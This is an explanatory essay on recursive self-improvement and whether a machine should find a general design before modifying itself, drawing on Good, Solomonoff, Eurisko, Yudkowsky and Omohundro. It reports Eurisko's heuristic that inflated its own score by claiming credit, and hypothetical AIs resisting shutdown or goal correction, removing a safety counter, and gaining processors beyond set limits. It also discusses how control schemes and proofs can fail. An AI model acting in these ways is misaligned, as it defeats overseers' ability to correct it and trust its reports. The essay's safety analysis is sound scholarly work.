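# Staged and unconstrained recursive self-improvement: whether a machine should find a general design before it modifies itself

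## What it means for a machine to improve itself, and in what order

Recursive self-improvement is improvement in which each gain also raises the ability to make further gains. A computer program would do this if it became better at designing programs and used that skill to improve itself or design its replacement, with each improvement making the next one easier. For most of the idea's history, people have argued over whether this could happen and how fast. Another question is the order of the steps. A machine might start changing itself as soon as it can, or somebody might first look for a sound general design, meaning an architecture and a way of learning that work across many kinds of problem, and let the machine change itself only after that.

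### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, lectured at IBM's research laboratory in December 1958, and IBM printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it is about neurons and the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Near the end, Good argued that if somebody built a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, its owners could set it to design a better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" will clearly occur, in which machines take over all the problems of science and technology and people no longer have to work. He thought this might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

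Good also worried about how suddenly excellent machines would arrive. He guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary general-purpose computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. He did not explain how; presumably it would produce weaker but useful programs in the meantime. Good already cared about what came before the explosion as well as what came after it, but he did not yet propose stages, since he held nothing back from the machine.

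Good (1965) made the full argument a few years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He declared that the survival of man depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

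The premises do not justify that much certainty. They establish that the machine designs machines better than people do, but not that it can design one better than itself, and still less that its second improvement will be as large as its first.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An essay on Gizmodo complains that writers who quote the passage almost always drop this condition. The complaint is fair, and Yampolskiy (2015) quotes the passage without the condition in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. The condition implies that people build the machine first and then learn from it how to control it. Requiring a sound design before self-modification begins nearly reverses that order.

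### Learning, modification, improvement and recursion

Much confusion comes from using "self-improvement" for processes that have little in common. The mildest is learning within a fixed design. Good's 1959 lecture has a usable definition: an organisation with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns if it modifies the procedure in light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. An example is the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised and Good was assessing. An experimenter shows it shapes and reinforces the responses he regards as satisfactory. The reinforcement changes the strengths of certain connections inside the machine, but not the designer's rule for changing them.

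Self-modification is any change a running system makes to its own code, learned parameters, goals or hardware, whether or not the change is an improvement. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses the term more narrowly. He sorts self-improving software into three levels and reserves "self-modification" for the lowest, where nothing improves. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite their own code to evade detection software but keep the same underlying algorithm. The wider sense is more useful in an argument about order, because the worry there is about changes a system makes before anyone knows whether they are improvements. It also covers a perceptron that adjusts its own connections, but that case raises little worry because a fixed rule, written by people, governs every adjustment.

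At the middle level, the software gets better at its task but not at improving itself. Yampolskiy's example is the genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of candidate settings, scores each one against a fixed measure of success, breeds new candidates from the best, and repeats. The settings improve, but the breeding and scoring methods stay the same, so the program is no better at searching after a thousand rounds than it was at the start. Yampolskiy expects large gains early, while easy improvements remain, then fewer and smaller ones. He treats buying extra memory in much the same way, because a system with more memory performs better but is no better at improving itself. Engineering a faster type of memory would count as getting better at self-improvement.

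Recursive self-improvement is the top level. The software may replace its original algorithm with a different one, more than once, and each new version should be better than the original at producing the next. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015, but a hypothetical one is a program that writes a better program-writer, which then writes an even better one.

Good had also outlined this in 1959. He called a system's method for modifying its procedure a "procedure of type II", and said that a system that improves this method does learning of type II, "and so on" for higher types.

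A program can improve itself repeatedly without causing runaway improvement. For example, a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run, could optimise its own source code for speed. Yampolskiy suggests that the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that after a few more passes the gains would reach zero. (These figures are illustrative, not measured.) This is positive feedback, in which one increase causes another, but the increases shrink until they stop. Runaway improvement is the special case in which each gain is at least as large as the one before.

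Yampolskiy's definition is too strict. He describes a "truly" recursive system as one that escapes diminishing returns, which makes runaway improvement part of the definition. It is better to keep recursion and runaway separate, because otherwise someone who doubts that the gains would keep growing seems to be disputing the meaning of a term when their doubt is empirical.

### What there is to change

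The easiest part of a present-day AI system to alter is the layer around the model, which consists of standing instructions, notes and memory, and the programs the model may call. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this layer the harness and describes an agent's edits to it as the most concrete form of a system rewriting itself. It helps that people can read the harness and that changes to it accumulate, whereas a corrected draft is gone once the task is over.

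Program code in the wider sense comes next, including the code that trains models. The learned parameters come after that. They are the very large set of numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, and they determine most of what the network can do. Nobody can read them like code, so a change to them is harder to inspect than a change to an instruction.

A change to a system's planning routine may make it better or worse at pursuing the same goal, but a change to the goal itself changes what counts as better. Keeping the goal fixed while the system's abilities change is called goal preservation. Yampolskiy asks but does not settle whether some parts of a self-improving program, such as its encoded goals and the module that verifies changes, would have to pass unchanged from one version to the next. He compares these parts to the stretches of DNA that related species share.

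Chen and colleagues draw their main dividing line in nearly the same place. In what they call bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, such as a set of tests or a proof checker. This process tends to settle, and people can measure it. In the open-ended kind, the system also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. It has no fixed external evaluator, and nothing in principle makes it settle. Almost all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind.

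Chips and data centres come last, and they take much longer to change than software. A program can edit its source code in moments and copy the result to another machine almost as quickly; Yampolskiy lists both abilities among the advantages an AI would have over human programmers. By contrast, engineers must design a new chip, a factory must make it, and somebody must install it in a building with enough power and cooling. Even if a machine could design the chip in hours, it would still have to wait for the factory to make it.

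Yampolskiy thinks hardware gains will mostly just make a system faster, and that it needs new algorithms to become better at improving itself. That seems right as a tendency, though his own memory example shows that hardware can be part of the loop. Hardware changes would be slow because they depend on suppliers, builders and electricity companies, any of whom can delay them. People have much less time to intervene when a system changes its software. A bad edit can spread just as quickly as a good one, and people can undo it only if someone kept the old version and still has the power to restore it.

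### Searching for a design and installing one

Design search means looking for and testing a better design without installing it in the system that does the searching. For example, a program that plans delivery rounds for a fleet of vans might write a new planning routine for itself. It could then copy itself, put the new routine into the copy, run the original and the copy on the same thousand days of past orders, and report which did better. The program sending out the vans would remain unchanged.

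Another version skips the copy and overwrites its old routine with the new one, which is self-modification. Suppose the new routine has a fault that leaves out addresses that are hard to reach, which makes its rounds look very short. If the program tested the routine in a copy, the old planner is still running, and a person can find the missing addresses by comparing the two sets of rounds. If the program installed the routine at once, the faulty planner now proposes the next change and perhaps judges it too.

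Testing a change in a copy of the machine does not guarantee that the change is an improvement. If the test counts only miles driven, the faulty routine will score better in the copy too. Good raised the underlying difficulty in 1959, when he asked how a machine could recognise that it had improved its way of classifying things. He found that one could write down a criterion for simple cases, but not easily for more general ones.

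A third possibility, which may be the most important for present-day AI, is that a system designs all or part of a successor without changing its own code. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in the current debate refers to. Yampolskiy had already noted that if most of the code changes from one generation to the next, it is hard to say what has stayed the same. He separates direct improvement, where the system makes all the changes itself, from indirect improvement, where people and AI systems, or several AI systems together, make them. Successors are a problem for staging, because a rule against self-modification does not by itself stop a chain of systems, each better than the last at designing the next.

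In staged self-improvement, a machine may not modify itself, or may do so only within limits, until a stated condition is met. In the version discussed here, the condition is a sound general design, which people and machines must find by design search. Defenders of this approach hope to catch faults in a test copy, before those faults can shape every later change.

Unconstrained self-improvement lets a machine modify itself from the start, with no outside limit on the kind or speed of change. Its attraction is that the machine's early gains would help to find a good design, so the search would not be limited to the pace of its human designers.

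Either order could begin with an initial system built to improve its own architecture. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", calls this a seed AI. Yampolskiy would ideally have a seed AI improve itself up to a certain level of intelligence, then pause and wait for instructions, which is already a kind of staging.

Few writers argue for self-improvement without any limits. Good wanted the machine to be docile and to aim to serve. The Gödel machine, a theoretical program, may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, defends using AI to improve AI in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, yet he calls it "a bad idea" to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. So writers disagree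 about which limits should come first, such as a limit on when self-modification may begin, a test that each change must pass, or a requirement that a person approve the result.

In late 2026, AI R&D is partly automated. AI systems do some of the research and engineering that produce later AI systems, but people still direct the work. Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, meaning it can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, a September Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI has announced an automated "research intern" that works under human direction on well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November finding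 that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has deployed externally to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Whether this is recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Some companies count any feedback from AI into the next model, while others count only a fully autonomous process. Ball calls the first kind weak recursion and compares it to smiths using iron to make more iron. He sees almost no evidence of the strong kind, in which a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor. Chen and colleagues say that people remain in the loop because they choose which problems to work on.

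## The argument for finding a general design first

No single text seems to state the whole argument for finding a general design before a machine modifies itself. Its parts come from several writers, not all of whom were trying to make this argument. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of machine learning, considered what a machine would need before it could usefully work on itself, and Yudkowsky considered what might go wrong if it started too early. Their reasons and the point about testing copies make up five premises.

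1. Gains compound, so a small difference between two starting designs can grow into a large one. This premise is about capability.
2. Later versions inherit faults in the first design. Each version writes or chooses the next, so a fault in the part that does the choosing tends to survive. This is about capability if the fault wastes effort, and about safety if it bends what the system pursues.
3. An early system is the poorest judge of changes to itself. It is the least able system in the whole series, and every later one depends on its choices. This too is about both.
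4. A capable system may protect its goals. Suppose a system's goal is to keep delivery costs down, and people want to make it care about drivers' hours as well. Judged by delivery costs, that change is a bad one, so the system has a reason to prevent it. If it is able enough, it may succeed. This premise is about safety.
5. People can throw away a design that they have tested only in a copy, as in the example of the delivery planner. This is mainly about safety, though it also saves work.

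If all five premises hold, a machine should search for a general design before it modifies itself. Someone who thinks no machine will resist correction can drop the premise about protected goals and still favour this order because it wastes less effort.

Because improvements compound, a machine that first spends time finding a better design can overtake one that starts improving itself immediately. In a hypothetical example, one machine starts at once and improves by 5% each round, while another spends the first 20 rounds looking for a better design and then improves by 10% each round. The late starter catches up at about round 41 and stays ahead. But the example assumes that the early starter stays at 5%. A machine that can rewrite itself might find the better design along the way, in which case waiting would have no advantage.

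These premises support finding a good design before self-modification begins, but they do not show why the design should be general. Solomonoff is the best source for that argument.

### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff considered self-improvement from the start of artificial intelligence research. Solomonoff (1956), in *An Inductive Inference Machine*, described a machine that learns arithmetic from worked examples, and remarked in the preface that one could also program such a machine to work on improving itself. He circulated the report at the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave the field its name. Solomonoff (1966) counted designing a machine that can "adequately improve its own performance" among the important areas of research.

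In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) tried to forecast the field as an ordered series of milestones. Milestone A was the Dartmouth workshop. Milestone B was a general theory of problem solving, which would have to cover how a machine learns from data and from its own experience of solving problems, invents and tests new concepts, stores information in a useful form, and does all this on real computers. Milestone C was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. Later milestones ran up to a machine with many times the capacity of all the world's computer scientists.

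Solomonoff called Milestone B the most critical bottleneck. He guessed that it was most likely 2 to 25 years away, and that self-improvement might follow within another 5 or 10. He complained that the commercial success of expert systems (programs that hold many facts about one narrow field) had drawn bright students away, leaving too few people working on general theory.

His evidence was two failures. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had built the General Problem Solver, an early program meant to handle many kinds of problem, but could not get it to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several fields, but Lenat had not got it to devise good heuristics, or rules of thumb, for itself. Lenat was still optimistic and working on it.

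The failure of two programs to improve themselves is weak evidence that a general theory would have helped them. Solomonoff described the General Problem Solver as a first attempt at a general theory, so its failure might equally suggest that generality is not enough. The better reason to find a general design first, which he left mostly unstated, is that improving a problem solver is itself an unusually open-ended problem. Detailed knowledge of mineral prospecting does not especially equip a program to solve it.

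J. S. Hall (2007) offers some historical support. By his account, attempts to build programs that keep improving themselves had failed for half a century, and sceptics called the hope that one would succeed the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall considers whether there is a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He also points out that people might be able to build a machine as intelligent as themselves even if neither they nor the machine had reached that level. If there is such a threshold, a weak machine that starts changing itself early will usually run out of improvements. That is a reason to build something better first, though it has no bearing on whether self-improvement is dangerous.

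Solomonoff's reason also concerned capability. He forecast that a general theory would come before useful self-improvement, but he did not say that anyone should hold a machine back until the theory was ready. He did recognize the dangers. According to *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, by his widow Grace Solomonoff (2026), he called as a student for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, and nobody responded. In a 1967 report he compared supervising very intelligent machines to handling ambitious subordinates, and proposed a remedy. In the 1985 essay he worried about what happens to society when a hundred years' worth of inventions arrive in one year. He also wrote there that people would be foolish to use a technology that nobody could explain to them. This is close to a rule for staging, but he applied it only to the machines' inventions, not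 to their changes to themselves.

Forty years later, the forecast looks half right. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes several programs that rewrite their own code, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of its variants. Nobody has produced the general theory that Solomonoff wanted. But the language models inside today's AI agents came from one very general method, training a network to predict what comes next, and Solomonoff had argued since 1956 that prediction was central to artificial intelligence. So one could say the general design did come first and only the theory is missing. That is little comfort to anyone who favours staging for safety, because the theory is the part that might let people judge a change before making it.

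### A machine in two phases

Solomonoff's designs show more exactly what he thought had to come first. They rest on algorithmic probability, his method of prediction. The algorithmic probability of a string of symbols is the chance that a general-purpose computer, given random bits as its program, produces output that begins with that string. Short programs turn up by chance more often than long ones, so data with a short explanation gets a high probability. He had proved that this method finds any describable regularity, given a fairly small amount of data. Nobody can compute algorithmic probability exactly, so a real machine has to approximate it.

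Solomonoff's late paper *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* describes a machine that he called Phase 1 of a larger project. People give it a training sequence of steadily harder problems, posed as pairs of inputs and outputs, and it looks for a program that turns each input into the right output. A "guiding probability distribution" gives the probability that each candidate program is the answer, and the machine tries likely and quick candidates first. After each success it updates the distribution so that pieces of programs that worked become more likely.

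How long the search takes depends heavily on the probability distribution that guides it. Finding a solution takes roughly *t*/*p*, where *t* is the time needed to generate and test it and *p* is the probability the distribution assigns it. In Solomonoff's example, a solution takes a millionth of a second to test and has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, so the search would take 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years. If the machine finds enough regularity in its earlier solutions to describe new ones in half the length, the probability rises to its square root, 10⁻⁸, and the search takes 100 seconds.

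Phase 2 adds problems where the machine must find the best answer it can in a fixed time. Solomonoff's example is spending ten minutes on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. He wrote that most practical problems in science and engineering are of this kind, as is the problem of improving Phase 1's guiding distribution. The machine can't check a distribution against a correct answer, but it can judge whether one distribution is better than another. A machine that can work on this problem can "significantly improve itself", and the arithmetic above shows how much there is to gain.

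The order of the phases follows from what each machine can do. Phase 1 cannot improve itself because self-improvement is not the kind of problem it handles. Until Phase 2, people must improve the search method. Solomonoff wrote that if Phase 1 fails to learn, the training sequence or the updating method is at fault, and people must change one of them. At worst, they would have to program new functions in by hand, which he called "Brain Surgery" and hoped to avoid.

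Solomonoff had described this division of labour thirty years earlier in *LevinSearch79*, a set of private working notes (Solomonoff, 1979). One machine, TM1, solves problems, and another, TM2, looks for ways to improve TM1. "Initially, I will be TM2", he wrote. Later, TM1 would take over the job and treat its own improvement as one more problem. He noted that he might bias the search while acting as TM2 and would have to be careful. Such a bias would be a fault in the first design that later designs inherit, although here a person would introduce it.

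Solomonoff's papers do not put a strict barrier between finding a general design and self-modification. Phase 1 already modifies itself in the wide sense, as the perceptron does, though by a method that people wrote. In a 2002 abstract in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff was pleased to have expressed the updating method as a problem of the type his system normally solves, so that "we can simply ask the system to update itself". He even thought the whole system could in effect replace itself with a more efficient one. The machine in these papers does not need permission to improve itself. It starts when it is able to, and Solomonoff expected a general design to give it that ability.

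### What Eurisko did to its own scores

Eurisko got far enough with self-modification to show how a weak system can misjudge its own changes.

Lenat, then at Stanford, had earlier written a program called AM that made discoveries in mathematics and then stopped making them. *EURISKO* attributes this to AM's inability to discover new heuristics. Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so it could apply them to one another and write new ones. Each concept was a record with slots, including one called Worth, which held a score of up to 1,000, and one that named the concept's creator.

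The slots worked well when something outside the program determined the scores. Lenat had Eurisko design fleets for Traveller, a game of space combat, and made the fleets fight one another. The Energy Gun's Worth fell from an initial 500 to 100 as it proved a poor weapon, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. At first every concept had Lenat's name in its creator slot, but as the program played, more and more concepts had the name of the heuristic that had made them.

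Heuristics in Eurisko earned credit for what they discovered, which caused a problem. One heuristic that the program had written quickly rose to a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see why it was so good. By watching it closely, they found that whenever the program made a conjecture with a high score, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Tricks of this kind were hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. Lenat eventually put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it.

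Another of Eurisko's rules failed, but luck limited the damage. The program found that rules written by people tended to be better than its own, so it wrote a rule to delete every machine-made rule. According to Forsyth (1984), in *The Expert Systems Phenomenon*, the new rule deleted itself first. The observation behind the rule may well have been correct, but if the program had worked through its rules in a different order, it could have deleted much of what it had learned.

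These anecdotes should not carry too much weight, because outsiders could not check them for decades. According to LessWrong, Eurisko's code became public only after Lenat died in 2023, when it turned up in the archives of the Stanford AI Laboratory. The anecdotes do illustrate the premise that an early system is a poor judge of changes to itself, since Eurisko's own measure ranked the useless self-crediting heuristic near the top.

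Lenat's experience with Eurisko does not support the premise that late correction is hard. He saw the fault, stopped it and carried on, and Eurisko was far too weak to prevent this. His remedy also fits poorly with the design-first argument. He made one part of Eurisko off-limits to modification and let the program keep modifying the rest, instead of halting self-modification until he had a better design. He learned which part to protect only by running the program.

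### Drift, then freezing

The safety version of the argument is about a system that does become able to object. Yudkowsky (2008) set it out briefly in *What I Think, If Not Why*, during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He expected that an AI would at some point become able to improve itself strongly and sustainably, and that its abilities would then increase vastly, perhaps in a week or in two years. He contrasted two ways this could happen.

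In the case he thought likely by default, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its changes make it more capable overall, but some also shift its values slightly, and it cannot yet tell which. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to make changes that are guaranteed to preserve its values. From then on it makes only changes of that kind, which permanently fixes its values in their drifted state.

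He wanted the builders to understand the design deeply enough to have the guarantee before the AI first changes itself. The AI would then never make a change that might alter its values, and the guarantee would hold through a billion changes in a row.

The danger lies in the period when a system can change itself but cannot yet do so without disturbing its goals. Before this period, the goals are whatever the builders put in, and people can still correct them. Afterward, the system is able and motivated to keep the goals it has. Finding a general design first is a way to eliminate the period in between. This also explains why Yudkowsky wanted insight from people and was not content with a period of trials. He wrote that testing alone cannot guarantee that people have passed on their values successfully, and that a single misstep could be fatal.

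Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon drew a similar contrast in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They thought an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

Yudkowsky said in the post that he was listing his positions without justifying them. Several steps still need defending, including the freezing. A reader replied that if the process took two years and the AI was visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Others answered that a project could keep its work secret for that long. The difficulty of late correction therefore depends on speed and secrecy as much as on the system's goals.

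Another issue is goal drift. A system that cares about its goals has its own reason to be careful, even before it can guarantee anything. Alexey Turchin, in *Levels of AI Self-Improvement*, suggests that an AI may prefer slow, small changes at a low level because these are more likely to keep its goals stable, so it would in effect stage its own improvement. But he adds that an AI under threat or short of time might choose a more radical rewrite, with bigger gains and a higher risk that the next version has different goals. Caution also takes some competence, as illustrated by Eurisko's attempt at it, a rule for deleting machine-made rules.

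If the builders get the goals wrong, a guarantee of goal preservation will keep the wrong goals intact through a billion changes. Yudkowsky knew this, and he insisted that English sentences such as "make people happy" cannot describe the values that such a system should have. So his version requires the right goals as well as a sound general design before self-improvement starts.

### How small risks add up

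A long series of changes worries people who would accept any one of them, because the risks accumulate. Suppose that each change has a 1% chance of damaging the system's goals. The goals then have a 99% chance of surviving one change, but only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of surviving 100. The last column of the table gives the number of trial changes, all harmless, that testers would need to see to be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than the figure in the first column.

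| Chance that one change damages the goals | Goals intact after 100 changes | Goals intact after 1,000 changes | Harmless trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | about 30,000 |

For a 99% chance of surviving Yudkowsky's billion changes, the risk from each one would have to be about one in a hundred billion. Confirming a risk that low by testing would take some 300 billion harmless changes in a row, which nobody could carry out. He is right that testing alone cannot be enough if the number of changes is anywhere near a billion, though it might be if the number is closer to 100.

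This calculation assumes that the changes are independent, that each carries the same risk, and that nothing ever repairs the damage. Probably none of these assumptions is exactly true.

Changes to one system share a designer and a judge, so their risks are probably not independent. Suppose that half of all possible designs never damage their goals and the other half do so in 2% of changes. The average risk is still 1%, but the chance that a system picked at random gets through 100 changes with its goals undamaged is now about 57%, and nearly nine in ten of the survivors are sound designs. Here the choice of design matters more than luck with any particular change, and anyone who could tell the two kinds apart beforehand could remove the whole risk by choosing a sound one. This is probably the best argument for finding a general design first.

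The risk may also fall as the system gets better at judging its own changes. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth of its current value with each change, the goals have about a 90% chance of surviving all 100 changes, and about two-thirds of the total risk comes from the first ten. This fits the premise that an early system is the poorest judge, and suggests that the early changes are the ones to withhold or supervise.

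The argument for finding a general design first is weaker if damaging changes can be undone. A check that catches and undoes nine in ten of them cuts the risk per change from 1% to 0.1%, as a design ten times safer would, and raises the chance of survival from 37% to 90%. The check works only as long as the system lets people undo its changes.

### Can anyone recognise a sound design?

This argument assumes that people can tell a sound design from an unsound one before it runs, and they may not be able to. Lenat wrote Eurisko and still did not foresee the heuristic that recorded itself as the source of other rules' work. If builders can learn what is wrong with a design only by letting it modify itself, then searching for a design first cannot ensure that it is sound before self-modification begins.

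Part of the answer is that a design can be tested by running it in an isolated copy. Lenat's team could have let Eurisko rewrite itself in isolation and seen the same score of 999. Faults that show up early and often are easy to find this way, and removing them is worthwhile even if others remain. By the arithmetic above, a few thousand trials without a failure are enough to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

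People can choose the better of two designs without recognising the best one. Solomonoff made this point about approximations to algorithmic probability. As with trial routes in the travelling salesman problem, one can always tell which of two approximations is better, but never how far either is from the best possible. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive of variants allows similar comparisons between versions of a program.

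Some researchers take the objection as a reason to give up on judging changes in advance. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) describes a system in which new code starts with a low reliability score, below that of established code, so it has little influence until evidence in its favour builds up. If a piece of code leads to bad results, the system replaces it with several better candidates. The paper justifies this approach on the grounds that searching for a formal proof that a change is useful takes too much computation. This limits the harm that any one fault can do, but the system learns about faults from their effects on its own operation, so the approach suits faults that people can tolerate.

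Limited tests are worst at finding faults that appear only once a system becomes more capable. Testing a planning routine on a thousand days of past delivery orders will show whether it leaves out awkward addresses, but not what the system would do if it could hide its mistakes from the people who check them, because it can't do that at the time of the test. The safety argument depends most on catching this kind of fault, which is the kind its premise about protected goals concerns.

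A design phase that exists for safety also needs a standard for when to stop. If nobody can tell how far a design is from the best, more searching might always find something better, so "sound" has to mean something people can check, such as a certain number of harmless trials at a certain level of ability. Without such a standard, the phase will end whenever the builders lose patience. Solomonoff did not need to set one, because in his scheme the machine moves on once it is able to.

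## Proposals that limit self-improvement step by step

It is difficult to decide when a long design phase should end, so some proposals replace it with many limited steps, each with its own condition. The builders then need only a design that is sound enough for the next step, which should be easier to recognise than one that is permanently sound. But they must give permission for each step, and may eventually give it in error. The schemes differ a lot in how bad such an error would be.

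### Safe-AI scaffolding

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, worries that nearly any goal gives a capable machine reasons to resist control. In slides from 2011, he imagined a robot whose only goal is to beat highly rated chess players. It cannot play while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. It also has reasons to acquire resources and copy itself, which would let it play more chess, and to acquire better algorithms, which would let it play better.

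His remedy is a chain of systems, each of which helps design the next. Before running the first system, S1, its builders prove five things about it. It will run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions and improve itself only in specified ways, and no computation it starts will break these rules. Four of the five correspond almost one for one to the chess robot's harmful incentives. None of the five concerns the system's goals, which makes the early steps easier, because a builder can prove that a system stays within a memory limit without first defining what people value.

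Omohundro wants a chain of AI systems because he thinks people will need capable AI to work out how to make capable AI safe. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) compares the problem to building a stone arch. An arch is unstable until it is finished, so ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden form and removed it once the arch could stand. The comparison is a little too favorable to the proposal, because those builders had seen finished arches stay up, whereas nobody has seen the last system in Omohundro's chain.

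One link might work as follows (the figures are invented). People build S1 to run on 1,000 processors in one building. It may revise the rules of thumb that guide its searches, but not the code that counts its processors, and it must stop if an operator's signal stops. The builders write these limits in a formal language, add a model of the chips, the machine code and the operating system, and prove that S1 will keep to the limits.

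S1 then designs its successor, S2, starting with the hardware. A proof about a program is only as reliable as the model of the machine it runs on, and engineers did not design today's chips to be easy to model, so S1 designs a chip that fits its model more closely. S2 may use 10,000 processors and rewrite its whole planning method, and S1 writes a proof that S2 will stay within these wider limits. Omohundro does not say who would check the proof, but people could use a proof checker, a fairly short program that confirms that each line follows from earlier ones. If the proof passes, they make the chips, install S2 and set it to work on S3.

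A proof checker cannot establish whether the limits were the right ones. The model of the chip might omit a way for heavy use of one part of memory to corrupt the part next to it. Or nobody may have thought to limit what S2 can ask of people, and it gets more processors by persuading a customer to rent them. S1's limits would not prevent either failure, because they cover computations that S1 starts, whereas people start S2, and S2 is meant to be less constrained than S1. Safety therefore depends entirely on S2's own proof. If people accept that proof in error, a more powerful system with an unnoticed fault designs S3 and writes the proof that S3 is safe.

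The specifications also get harder to write as systems become less constrained. Omohundro (2015), in *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, noted that early systems have simple safety properties because they are so constrained, and that the properties are more challenging for systems that act directly in the world. He said he would present approaches to the harder cases later, so the scheme is clearest for the systems that cause the least concern.

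Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of safety proposals, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), gives a reason to distrust even correct proofs. Cryptographers have proved many communication protocols secure, but attackers later broke working versions of them because the proofs' assumptions did not match how people had built the protocols. Verifying that a change preserves respect for human values looks much harder, and Sotala and Yampolskiy allow that it may be impossible. They want researchers to attempt it anyway, since they see no other way to be highly confident that a system is safe.

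They make a related complaint about the philosopher Stuart Armstrong's proposal to monitor a very intelligent system through a chain of progressively weaker ones, with people at the bottom. Any link might fail to understand the smarter system above it, and somebody still has to build a trustworthy first link. Scaffolding handles the first problem better, because people can check a proof without understanding the system that found it. It has no special solution to the second, although Omohundro can at least keep the first link very limited.

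### A limit on speed

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed a way to slow self-improvement down. Whether a program can take off, meaning improve itself far beyond human level very quickly, depends on its computing power and how good it is at rewriting its own code. Neither is connected to how well its builders have taught it to care about people, so an AI might be able to take off before its goals are ready. In that case, Yudkowsky wanted the builders to ask it to wait while they caught up, a delay he called a "controlled ascent".

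For a primitive program, he thought a counter would be enough. His example is a program like Eurisko that makes about 1,000 improvements on an average day, such as writing a new heuristic or finding a better setting. From time to time the programmers press a switch to confirm that they have checked the program and found nothing wrong. If 50,000 improvements pile up without this confirmation, the program stops trying to improve itself. If the total still reaches 51,000, perhaps because some learning continues automatically, the program saves its state and shuts down. It has to check the total at every improvement because a fast program might improve a great deal in an hour.

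The counter limits unreviewed change, so the program can run as fast as people are willing to watch it. At 10,000 improvements an hour, they would have to press the switch at least every five hours. If they all went on holiday for two weeks and the program kept to its usual pace, it would make about 14,000 improvements without reaching the limit.

Requiring programmers to press a switch is a weak check, though. Reviewing 50,000 changes at one minute each would take more than 800 hours, so in practice the programmers would judge the program by its general behaviour. If they missed a fault and pressed the switch, the program could make another 50,000 changes to the faulty version. They could go back to an older copy if they had kept one and noticed the fault in time.

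Yudkowsky listed several weaknesses of the counter. It would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very large improvements, or one that was over within the first 50,000 improvements. A program able to rewrite its own code might also wrongly classify the counter as a bug and remove it. Another problem is that the counter would include changes that were not useful. Eurisko's heuristic for taking credit for other rules' discoveries would have added one to the total, just as a useful heuristic would.

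For a more mature AI, he wanted the limit to be part of its goals. The AI would believe that too much improvement without outside guidance might leave it with bad goals, so after 50,000 unreviewed improvements it would regard further ones as slightly undesirable. For an AI of intermediate ability, he would use both methods. Its goals would include halting at 50,000 improvements and shutting down at 51,000, and ordinary code would force a shutdown at 51,050 if the AI had not already shut itself down.

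He saw that this might be circular. An AI that really understood why it should slow down would probably have good enough goals to improve safely at any speed, so the limit would add little. He answered that an AI can accept a request to wait without understanding all the reasons for it. It needs to believe that it may be mistaken and that its programmers' statements are evidence about what its goals should be. Even then, the limit works only until the AI can predict everything its programmers would say, because after that it learns nothing by asking them.

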